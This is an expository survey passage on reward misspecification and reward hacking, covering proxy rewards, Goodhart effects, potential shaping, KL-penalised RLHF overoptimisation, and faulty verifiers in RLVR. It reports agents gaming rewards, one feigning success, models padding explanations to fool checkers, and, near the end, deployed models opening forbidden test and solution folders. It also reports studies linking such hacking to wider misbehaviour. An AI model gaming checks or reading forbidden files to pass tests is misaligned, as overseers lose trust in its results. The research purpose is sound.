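Extra memory can also greatly increase the number of states. Recording the last ten choices between two actions multiplies it by up to 1,024, and the simulator bound in the previous section grows at least in proportion. Recording the full history makes the state grow with every step. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) works out the smallest memory that suffices for problems with a fixed final step, under certain conditions on the preferences. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them under every common plan for the future, and they remain equivalent after any common next step. How much this reduces the memory depends on the preferences, and in the worst case no histories can be merged.

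Some goals concern what could happen rather than what does. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to the agent to always be able to return to the starting state, whether or not it ever does. For any one transition model, the designer can list the states from which there is no way back and penalise them. For the original machine, the list contains only "broken". If a repair service opens, the list becomes empty, but the old reward still penalises "broken", which the instruction now allows. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function expresses such a goal under every transition model, unless the goal depends on T only trivially.

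## What happens when the written reward differs from the goal

Suppose p = 0.05 and the operator knows it, so the transition model is correct. The reward comes from a meter that counts parts, two for a fast hour and one for a slow hour. The meter also counts scrap, which makes up 40% of the parts from fast hours. Only usable parts are of value to the factory, so a fast hour is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The meter reading, which the algorithm maximises, is the proxy reward. The number of usable parts is the true reward.

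| Policy | Value by the proxy reward | Value by the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 13.79 | 8.28 |
| Always slow | 10 | 10 |

Value iteration on the proxy returns "always fast", which has a regret of 1.72.

Whether the scrap matters depends on the transition model. Under the true reward, running fast is best when p is below 1/45, or about 0.022. Under the proxy, the threshold is still 1/9, so the meter leads to the wrong policy when p is between the two. Outside that range, both rewards lead to the same policy.

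The mistake is easy to miss because both rewards rank single hours in the same order: fast, slow, broken. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts writing reward functions and found that they typically weighed each state and action by itself, although the algorithm maximises total reward over time. A designer who works that way would see nothing wrong with the meter's ranking.

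### Which proxies are safe to maximise

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when this is possible. For a given environment and set of policies, two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π' with

J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π'),

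where J₁ and J₂ are the values of a policy by the two rewards. At p = 0.05 the meter and the true reward are hackable, with always slow as π and always fast as π'. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no gain in the proxy can lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and 0 for the kitchen, is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

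This changes if the robot can choose at random. Under the two-room proxy, cleaning only the attic scores 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic with probability one half scores 0.5. The true reward ranks them the other way, at 1 and 1.5, so even the two-room proxy is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every finite environment. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because value is linear in a policy's discounted visit counts, so if the values under two rewards increase in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

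Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help, because the set of policies whose proxy value is within any fixed distance of the best contains an open set. The set of nearly deterministic policies also contains one.

For finite sets of policies, however, such as those that fix one action for each state, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the original does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that this theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The paper also extends the negative theorem to wrong transition models.

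The machine example shows why the condition matters. The only choice that makes a difference is how often to run the machine fast while it works, so the visit counts of all policies lie on a line from always slow to always fast. Along that line, a policy's value under any reward function rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant. A proxy whose value is not constant along the line therefore ranks the policies either exactly right or exactly backwards.

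Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, because it also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. Reward hacking is therefore possible when a pair of rewards is hackable, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

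### Hand-written rewards that went wrong

There are many documented cases of agents earning reward without doing what their designers intended. In a racing game, a boat learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. In a hide-and-seek simulation with no penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly. In several Atari games, agents repeated loops that gave a small reward each time. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, many of which involve gamed rewards. In one, an agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success. They conclude that large pre-trained models have not solved the problem and can make it worse.

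Anecdotes say little about which errors matter. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments, with nine deliberately wrong rewards in four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated COVID epidemic, a simulator of blood glucose in diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the errors into three kinds, which traffic control illustrates well:

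- Misweighting: the reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong importance, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little.
- Ontological error: the reward measures the wrong quantity for the right idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- Wrong scope: the reward covers only part of the problem, such as speeds on the highway but not on local streets.

For each proxy, the researchers trained neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks usually gained more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases the true reward fell. Those five were one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only error of scope. This suggests that measuring the wrong thing is worse than weighting the right things badly, but nine cases are too few to be sure.

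In four of the five cases the drop was sudden. In one of these, networks controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway, and the reward used average speed as a proxy for commuting time. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway could drive faster, but the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck. It would have been hard to predict this from the results for small networks.

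Longer training also lowered the true reward for one Atari proxy that had done no harm as networks grew. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even where hacking occurred, so a good correlation offered little protection.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could spot the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing scores 50%.

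The researchers chose which reward counted as "true". In the glucose experiment, the true reward was the patient's expected cost of treatment, and the proxy was the health risk. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. Reward hacking also occurred when a later experiment with the same simulator reversed the roles, making the patient's health the true reward and using a proxy that favoured cheaper insulin.

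### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, training on a proxy typically raises the true reward at first and then lowers it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) gave a geometric explanation for this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

The visit counts of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that fix one action for each state. The value of each reward function rises fastest in one direction in this space. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction inside the solid raises both values. When training reaches a face, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

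For example, take the machine that alternates between day and night shifts, never breaks down and is equally likely to start with either shift. Running it fast by day adds 1 to both rewards. Running it fast by night adds 0.5 to the proxy but takes 0.5 off the true reward, because so many of the parts are scrap. Training starts from a policy that runs fast half the time. At gamma = 0.9, the values relative to always running slow are:

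| Stage of training | Chance of fast by day | Chance of fast by night | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Reaches the edge | 1 | 0.75 | 6.88 | 3.13 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 7.50 | 2.50 |

At first, running the machine fast gains more during the day than it loses at night. Once the machine always runs fast during the day, the proxy reward can only increase if it runs fast on more nights.

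To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated 30,400 data points from small artificial environments. The true rewards were random, and each proxy was a blend of the true reward and another random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That figure includes drops of any size, and people don't design real rewards by blending in random ones, so we can't infer from it how often the effect occurs in practice.

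The geometry also leads to a rule for stopping early. The designer picks θ, the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when

(gain in proxy value) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin(θ) · (length of the proxy's direction vector).

In the example, θ is 53 degrees and its sine is 0.8. Sliding along the edge gains proxy value at 45% of the initial rate, which is less than 0.8, so training stops at the edge. The true value there is 3.13, which is better than 2.50 but worse than the best possible value of 5, which comes from running fast only by day. If the designer had set θ below 27 degrees, training would have continued to the end.

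The rule prevented the drop in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it reduced the reward by an average of between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. They therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. The rule also needs estimates of the visit counts, which take a lot of computation in large environments.

### Changing a reward without changing the goal

Designers sometimes change a reward to make learning easier. A true measure of success is often sparse, such as 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, so a learner may get no useful feedback for a long time. Booth and colleagues describe how experts usually add intermediate rewards and adjust them by trial and error until the learner does well. In their experiments, the resulting rewards could overfit one learning algorithm and its settings. Careless additions can also create loops like the ones in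 the Atari games.

Potential shaping avoids creating such loops. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell set out the method in 1999. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and adds

gamma · Φ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s'. In the discounted sum over a whole run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first. The additions therefore sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Since this is the same for every policy, the ranking of policies does not change.

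For the machine, let the potential be 10 in the working state and 0 in the broken state. This adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to the reward for an hour that leaves the machine working, and −10 for an hour in which it breaks. The total reward is then 0 for a slow hour. For a fast hour it is 0.2 if the machine keeps working and −8.8 if it breaks, or −0.25 on average. Slow is now better within a single hour, so the learner does not have to work out the later effect of a breakdown. The values of always slow and always fast are 0 and −1.72, each exactly 10 lower than before.

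Potential shaping makes it safe to add hints, but it also preserves a wrong ranking of policies, so the original reward still has to be right. Adding the same potential to the meter's reward gives the always-fast policy a value of 3.79 and the always-slow policy a value of 0, so the planner still runs the machine fast.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. If nobody can correct the proxy, another option is to limit how far the new policy departs from an existing one. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they know. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that some base policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy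 optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

Suppose the machine's operator has been running it fast half the time. Under that base policy, the meter reading has a high correlation with the true reward, 0.90, yet maximising the reading lowers the policy's true value from 8.98 to 8.28. Whether maximising the reading counts as hacking depends on the base policy. If the operator had always run the machine fast, it would change nothing and would not count as hacking.

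The definition does not distinguish a small loss from a disaster. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose a scale with two reference points. The first is the value if nobody deploys the agent. The second, usually much lower, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If a robot knocks over a vase, the value falls slightly below the first point, while a catastrophe undoes much of what people have built up.

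To prevent hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy value and maximise

J(π, proxy) − λ · √χ², with χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1.

Here J is the value multiplied by 1 − gamma, and μ and μ_base are the shares of discounted visits that the new policy and the base policy make to each state and action. The penalty grows quickly when the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely does. If λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, any policy that scores higher than the base policy is guaranteed to also have a higher true value.

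On the machine, switching from the base policy to always fast raises the proxy value by 1.55 but incurs a penalty of 2.67 on the same scale. For smaller moves towards fast, the gain and the penalty shrink in proportion, so the best choice is to stay with the base policy. This avoids the fall to 8.28, but it also misses the value of 10 from always running slow, because the proxy ranks always slow below the base policy.

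Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on three of Pan and colleagues' simulators, among others. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
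| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty on actions compares only what the two policies do in each state, so it can miss slow drift. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visits counts the unusual glucose levels directly.

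These results make the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because each method used its best penalty strength, and finding that strength required the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make this criticism in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, and they also found that the trained policies still visited states that the base policy never reached. The penalty should have prevented this, but the network that estimates the penalty had too little training.

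Their own method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across all reward functions that have correlation r with the proxy. For the always-fast policy on the machine, with the mean and spread of the true reward held fixed, the worst such reward function gives a value of 8.28, so the scrap example is the worst case. In their experiments, the method had better worst-case results than the original penalty and remained competitive on the true reward.

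The method still needs a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features lost its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training.

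### When a wrong reward helps

A reward can also be wrong in a way that speeds up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient training on a simplified problem with one prompt and a finite set of possible outputs. Each output has a score that determines its probability. In their simplest case, training changes the score at the rate

(probability of the output) × (its reward − the current average reward).

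Because an output's score grows in proportion to its probability, a common output with a decent reward can grow much faster than a rare output with an excellent one. Suppose the best output has reward 1 and probability 0.01, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.5, and everything else has reward −1. The average reward is −0.08, so the mediocre output's score grows at a rate of 0.44 and the best output's at 0.011, about forty times more slowly. The policy then concentrates on the mediocre output and gets stuck there. Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay stuck for an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

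Lowering the proxy reward of the mediocre output to −1 removes the trap. The average proxy reward falls to −0.98, the mediocre output's score shrinks, and the best output's score grows at a rate of 0.020. This proxy is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues because it ranks the mediocre output no higher than the worst ones. A randomised policy that usually gives a worst output and occasionally the best one can therefore earn more proxy reward than a policy that always gives the mediocre output, but less true reward. Training on this proxy still leads to the best output sooner than training on the true reward.

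Other errors make almost no difference. A wrong reward for an output that is very unlikely at the start has little effect for a limited period of training. The same is usually true if the output's proxy reward is below the initial average, unless it is the best output. The familiar harmful error is to give a bad output the highest proxy reward, but a middling proxy reward can also be harmful because the bad output can trap the policy in the same way.

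Shang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the model could end up learning only the easy one with half points, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. In some of these cases, though, the model learned both quickly with half points and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well.

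## Rewards learned from human comparisons or computed by programs

Developers of language models rarely write the whole reward by hand, because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. They mostly use two other methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. Both methods still produce proxy rewards, and their errors can be harder to find than a mistake in a hand-written formula.

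### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual model of how people choose goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a reward R(x, y), and that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, b) − R(x, a))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The developer fits a reward model R̂ by maximising the sum of log P over all the recorded choices. P depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

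The reward model is usually a language model that outputs one number instead of text, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. Some developers let another AI system make the comparisons, which is cheaper. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward then has the same blind spots as that system.

Suppose a model responds to a prompt with a good answer half the time, a poor one 49% of the time and a confident but harmful one 1% of the time. The true rewards for these answers are 1, 0 and −1. If people prefer the good answer to the poor one in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted difference in reward between the two is log(73/27), or about 1, which matches the true difference.

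The harmful answer appears in only about two of every 100 pairs, and there is a 4% chance that it wins both by luck. If it does, the likelihood keeps rising as the answer's fitted reward goes up, so the estimate depends on when the fitting stops. Suppose it stops when the reward reaches 3. A 4% chance is small for one answer, but a language model has a huge number of rare answers, and some of them will win all their comparisons by luck.

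### The KL penalty

The developer then trains the language model to maximise

Given a learned reward R̂(x, y) for response y to prompt x, the policy π can be trained to maximize E[R̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), π_ref is a reference policy, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it.

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the two differ, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The theory usually treats a whole answer as a single action, so there are no transitions or discounting. The best policy π(y | x) is then proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(R̂(x, y)/β).

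For the three answers, with fitted rewards of 1, 0 and 3, this gives:

| β | Good | Poor | Harmful | KL divergence | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 1.74 | 1.92 | −0.04 |
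| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 4.45 | 2.97 | −0.97 |

A large β limits the damage but leaves the poor answer with a third of the probability. If the reward model were correct, the smallest β would be best.

The table also shows how optimisation moves the policy away from the data the reward model was fitted to. The fitted reward of the harmful answer is too high by 4. This answer is so rare under the reference policy, which supplied the comparisons, that the average error is only 0.04. Under the policy optimised at β = 0.5, the average error is nearly 2. The reward model hasn't changed, but training raises the probability of answers it overrates, so its accuracy on the reference policy's answers becomes an increasingly poor guide to its accuracy on the trained policy's answers.

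### Low test error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low average error on its data but the policy that maximises it has high regret. They prove one reassuring result and several discouraging ones.

The reassuring result is that a low enough error does guarantee a low regret, provided that every state and action has some share of the data. If D(s, a) is that share, it is enough for the average error, as a fraction of the range of R, to be below

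(1 − gamma)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · (smallest D(s, a)) · L.

J is the value of a policy, each range is the largest value minus the smallest, and L is the tolerated regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

This guarantee is so demanding because it depends on the smallest share. For the machine at p = 0.2, always slow is worth 10 and always fast is worth 7.14. Suppose 97% of the data are slow hours of a working machine, and the other three combinations of state and action have 1% each. Guaranteeing only that the planner avoids the worst policy (L = 1) then requires an average error below 0.002. A reward model that assigns fast hours a reward of 2.9 instead of 2, and is otherwise correct, has an average error of 0.009. Under this model, always fast appears to be worth 10.36, so the planner picks it.

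If only one hour in ten thousand were fast, the same mistake would have an average error of 0.00009. So no fixed error threshold is safe for all data. Fluri and colleagues prove that a mismatch is possible whenever some bad policy stays almost entirely within state-action pairs that the data rarely cover. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which share a state-action pair, then no data distribution is safe at an average error of ε.

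In an online summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot. A harmful request has many possible harmful answers, in different languages or odd styles, and at least one style will be rare in the comparisons. The reward model can overrate that style with almost no increase in test error. A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. For any fixed β, a mismatch remains possible if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability. A weaker guarantee does hold with a penalty. If the error is small enough, the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already optimal for the penalised objective.

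These worst-case theorems show that a bad reward model could fit the data, but they don't show how often training produces one.

### How much optimisation a reward model can take

The first careful measurements came from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by treating a large "gold" reward model as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller proxy models learned from them. The researchers then optimised against each proxy in two ways: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

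- best-of-n: d(α − βd),
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty above). Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and larger proxy models had a smaller β and a higher peak. The researchers had fitted that curve on n up to 1,000, and it still held at 60,000.

In these experiments, a KL penalty was no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on the settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

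The 2022 curves do not say how α and β depend on the amount of comparison data, which is what a developer needs to know before choosing how far to optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled this gap. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

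The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can support a gain of at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations, the gain from picking the best of those answers. A policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller limit applies, so K should grow like log M. A smaller K wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

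Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward, though plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Returns diminish quickly under both: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by only 40%. The true reward again came from a model instead of people, and the study selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the formula still needs a test under ordinary RLHF.

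The KL penalty seems to matter in practice. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), well-tuned training with the penalty stayed close to the reference model, while a variant without a reference model was prone to overoptimisation.

### Rewards from programs

A verifiable reward is typically 1 if a program accepts the response and 0 if it doesn't. For mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a key. For code, it runs tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such rewards and traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3. DeepSeek popularized the approach with its R1 model in 2025, and most open reasoning models now use it.

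The usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

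Rewards computed by programs are inexpensive, need no human labels for each response, and can produce large gains from little data. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Its average score on unit tests for 90 other problems rose from 0.487 to 0.900.

But checkers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Tests for code more often err by accepting wrong answers. On 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a popular software benchmark, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. AI judges also tend to accept wrong answers, and some approve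 responses containing only a single symbol.

### Errors that training tolerates

If errors are random, the useful quantity is

J = 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate).

This J is the probability that the checker accepts a correct response minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one, and is unrelated to the value of a policy. A checker that accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones has J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that learning only slows while J is positive, stops when J is zero, and reverses when J is negative.

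Plesner and colleagues tested random errors by choosing each prompt with probability p and reversing every test result for all the responses to it. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the score with clean rewards for p up to 20%, and within 2 points at 30%. It fell clearly at 40%. The differences at the lower noise levels are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

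Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, which helps explain the tolerance. If each group is reversed with probability p, the advantages are on average (1 − 2p) times their correct values, so they keep the correct sign as long as p is below one half. Errors that affected responses or tests separately did more harm, and at a rate of 10% they lowered the best score from 0.900 to between 0.85 and 0.87. When a language model predicted the test results instead of running the code, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

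Other models may be less tolerant of wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test by only four points, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. They also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. One mathematical Qwen model gained 21.4 points from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, so a good result with such a model doesn't show that the checker was good.

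### Errors that training amplifies

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a faulty checker depends less on how often it errs than on whether the policy can find the error and repeat it. In one arithmetic experiment, the checker accepted any response that contained a certain word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

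The simplified training rule from the previous section (probability times reward above the average) shows how training can make falsely accepted answers more common. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 20% of the time, and a rejected answer 70% of the time. The average reward is 0.3, so the correct answer's score grows at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07 and the accepted wrong answer's at 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14. At first, both become more common as the rejected answer becomes less common. But the wrong answer's score keeps growing faster, and once the model rarely gives the rejected answer, the wrong answer becomes more common at the expense of the correct one.

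In a real model, answers share parameters, so learning one answer also changes the others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and derive the general condition under which the wrong share of accepted responses grows. The sum of two terms must be positive. The first term increases with the wrong share, as in the example. The second is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong responses over correct ones. The second term can also be negative and keep the wrong share down. In their simulations, correctness improved throughout when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

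They saw the same thing in a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had set up this shortcut and had first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples copied the hint, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how common it is.

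The training record can't show the problem, however detailed it is, because it would be the same if every response the checker accepted were correct. Moya and colleagues therefore audit accepted responses to check whether they are truly correct, and use the results to reduce the known errors without slowing the growth in acceptance. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses raised correctness on the digit task to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%.

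### Seven flawed checkers and an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate exactly how good each response is, which isn't possible in most experiments. An access rule allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features that determined it. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to find every minimal set of features that determines each decision. The true reward is high when the explanation names the relevant features and leaves out the rest.

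They trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact reward and against seven flawed checkers. It started with a true reward of 0.731 on rules it had not trained on. Where there are two numbers for one setting, they come from two runs:

| Checker | Flaw | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| AI judge | A language model identifies the named features | 0.865 |
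| Outdated rules | One rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature with a fixed probability | 0.821 at 5%; 0.678, 0.648 at 15%; 0.641 at 30% |
| Decision only | Ignores the explanation | 0.714 |
| Recall only | No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the named features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

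Naming more features never lowers the score from either of the last two checkers, so the model learned to pad its explanations. It named seven or eight features where three might be enough, and the checkers scored the results at nearly 1. With the decision-only checker, almost every response had the right decision, so the rewards within a group were equal and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

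Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes by testing the checkers on prepared explanations. They measured how often each checker scored the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. A checker that scored too low but mostly ranked explanations correctly did little harm. Checkers that scored too high did more harm for the same rate of ranking errors. On a second software setup, the sufficiency checker again lowered the true reward in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.2, and they could not explain the difference. They trained no model with more than four billion parameters.

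### Hacking by deployed models

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how often finished models take a shortcut when one is available. They used 89 programming and system administration tasks and placed the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the model could open but was not supposed to explore. Software recorded any access. The table gives the share of runs in which the model opened the files:

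| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic case, because a developer who knew about the shortcut would remove it. Each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. Other shortcuts went unrecorded, so the figures are lower bounds on the total rate of hacking in these tasks. Rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. Four of these models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in one benchmark, where the tests contradict the instructions, and on at most 2% in another.

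Models that learn to hack their rewards may also misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, that models which learned to hack their coding rewards also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models learned to hack in most settings, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In runs where models had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents and then used them, the average rate of misbehaviour across the tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test, where the rate reached 65% in the worst run. Some models already misbehaved more after training on the documents,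 before any reinforcement learning, so hacking may not explain all of the increase.

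## How errors in a transition model affect value and choice

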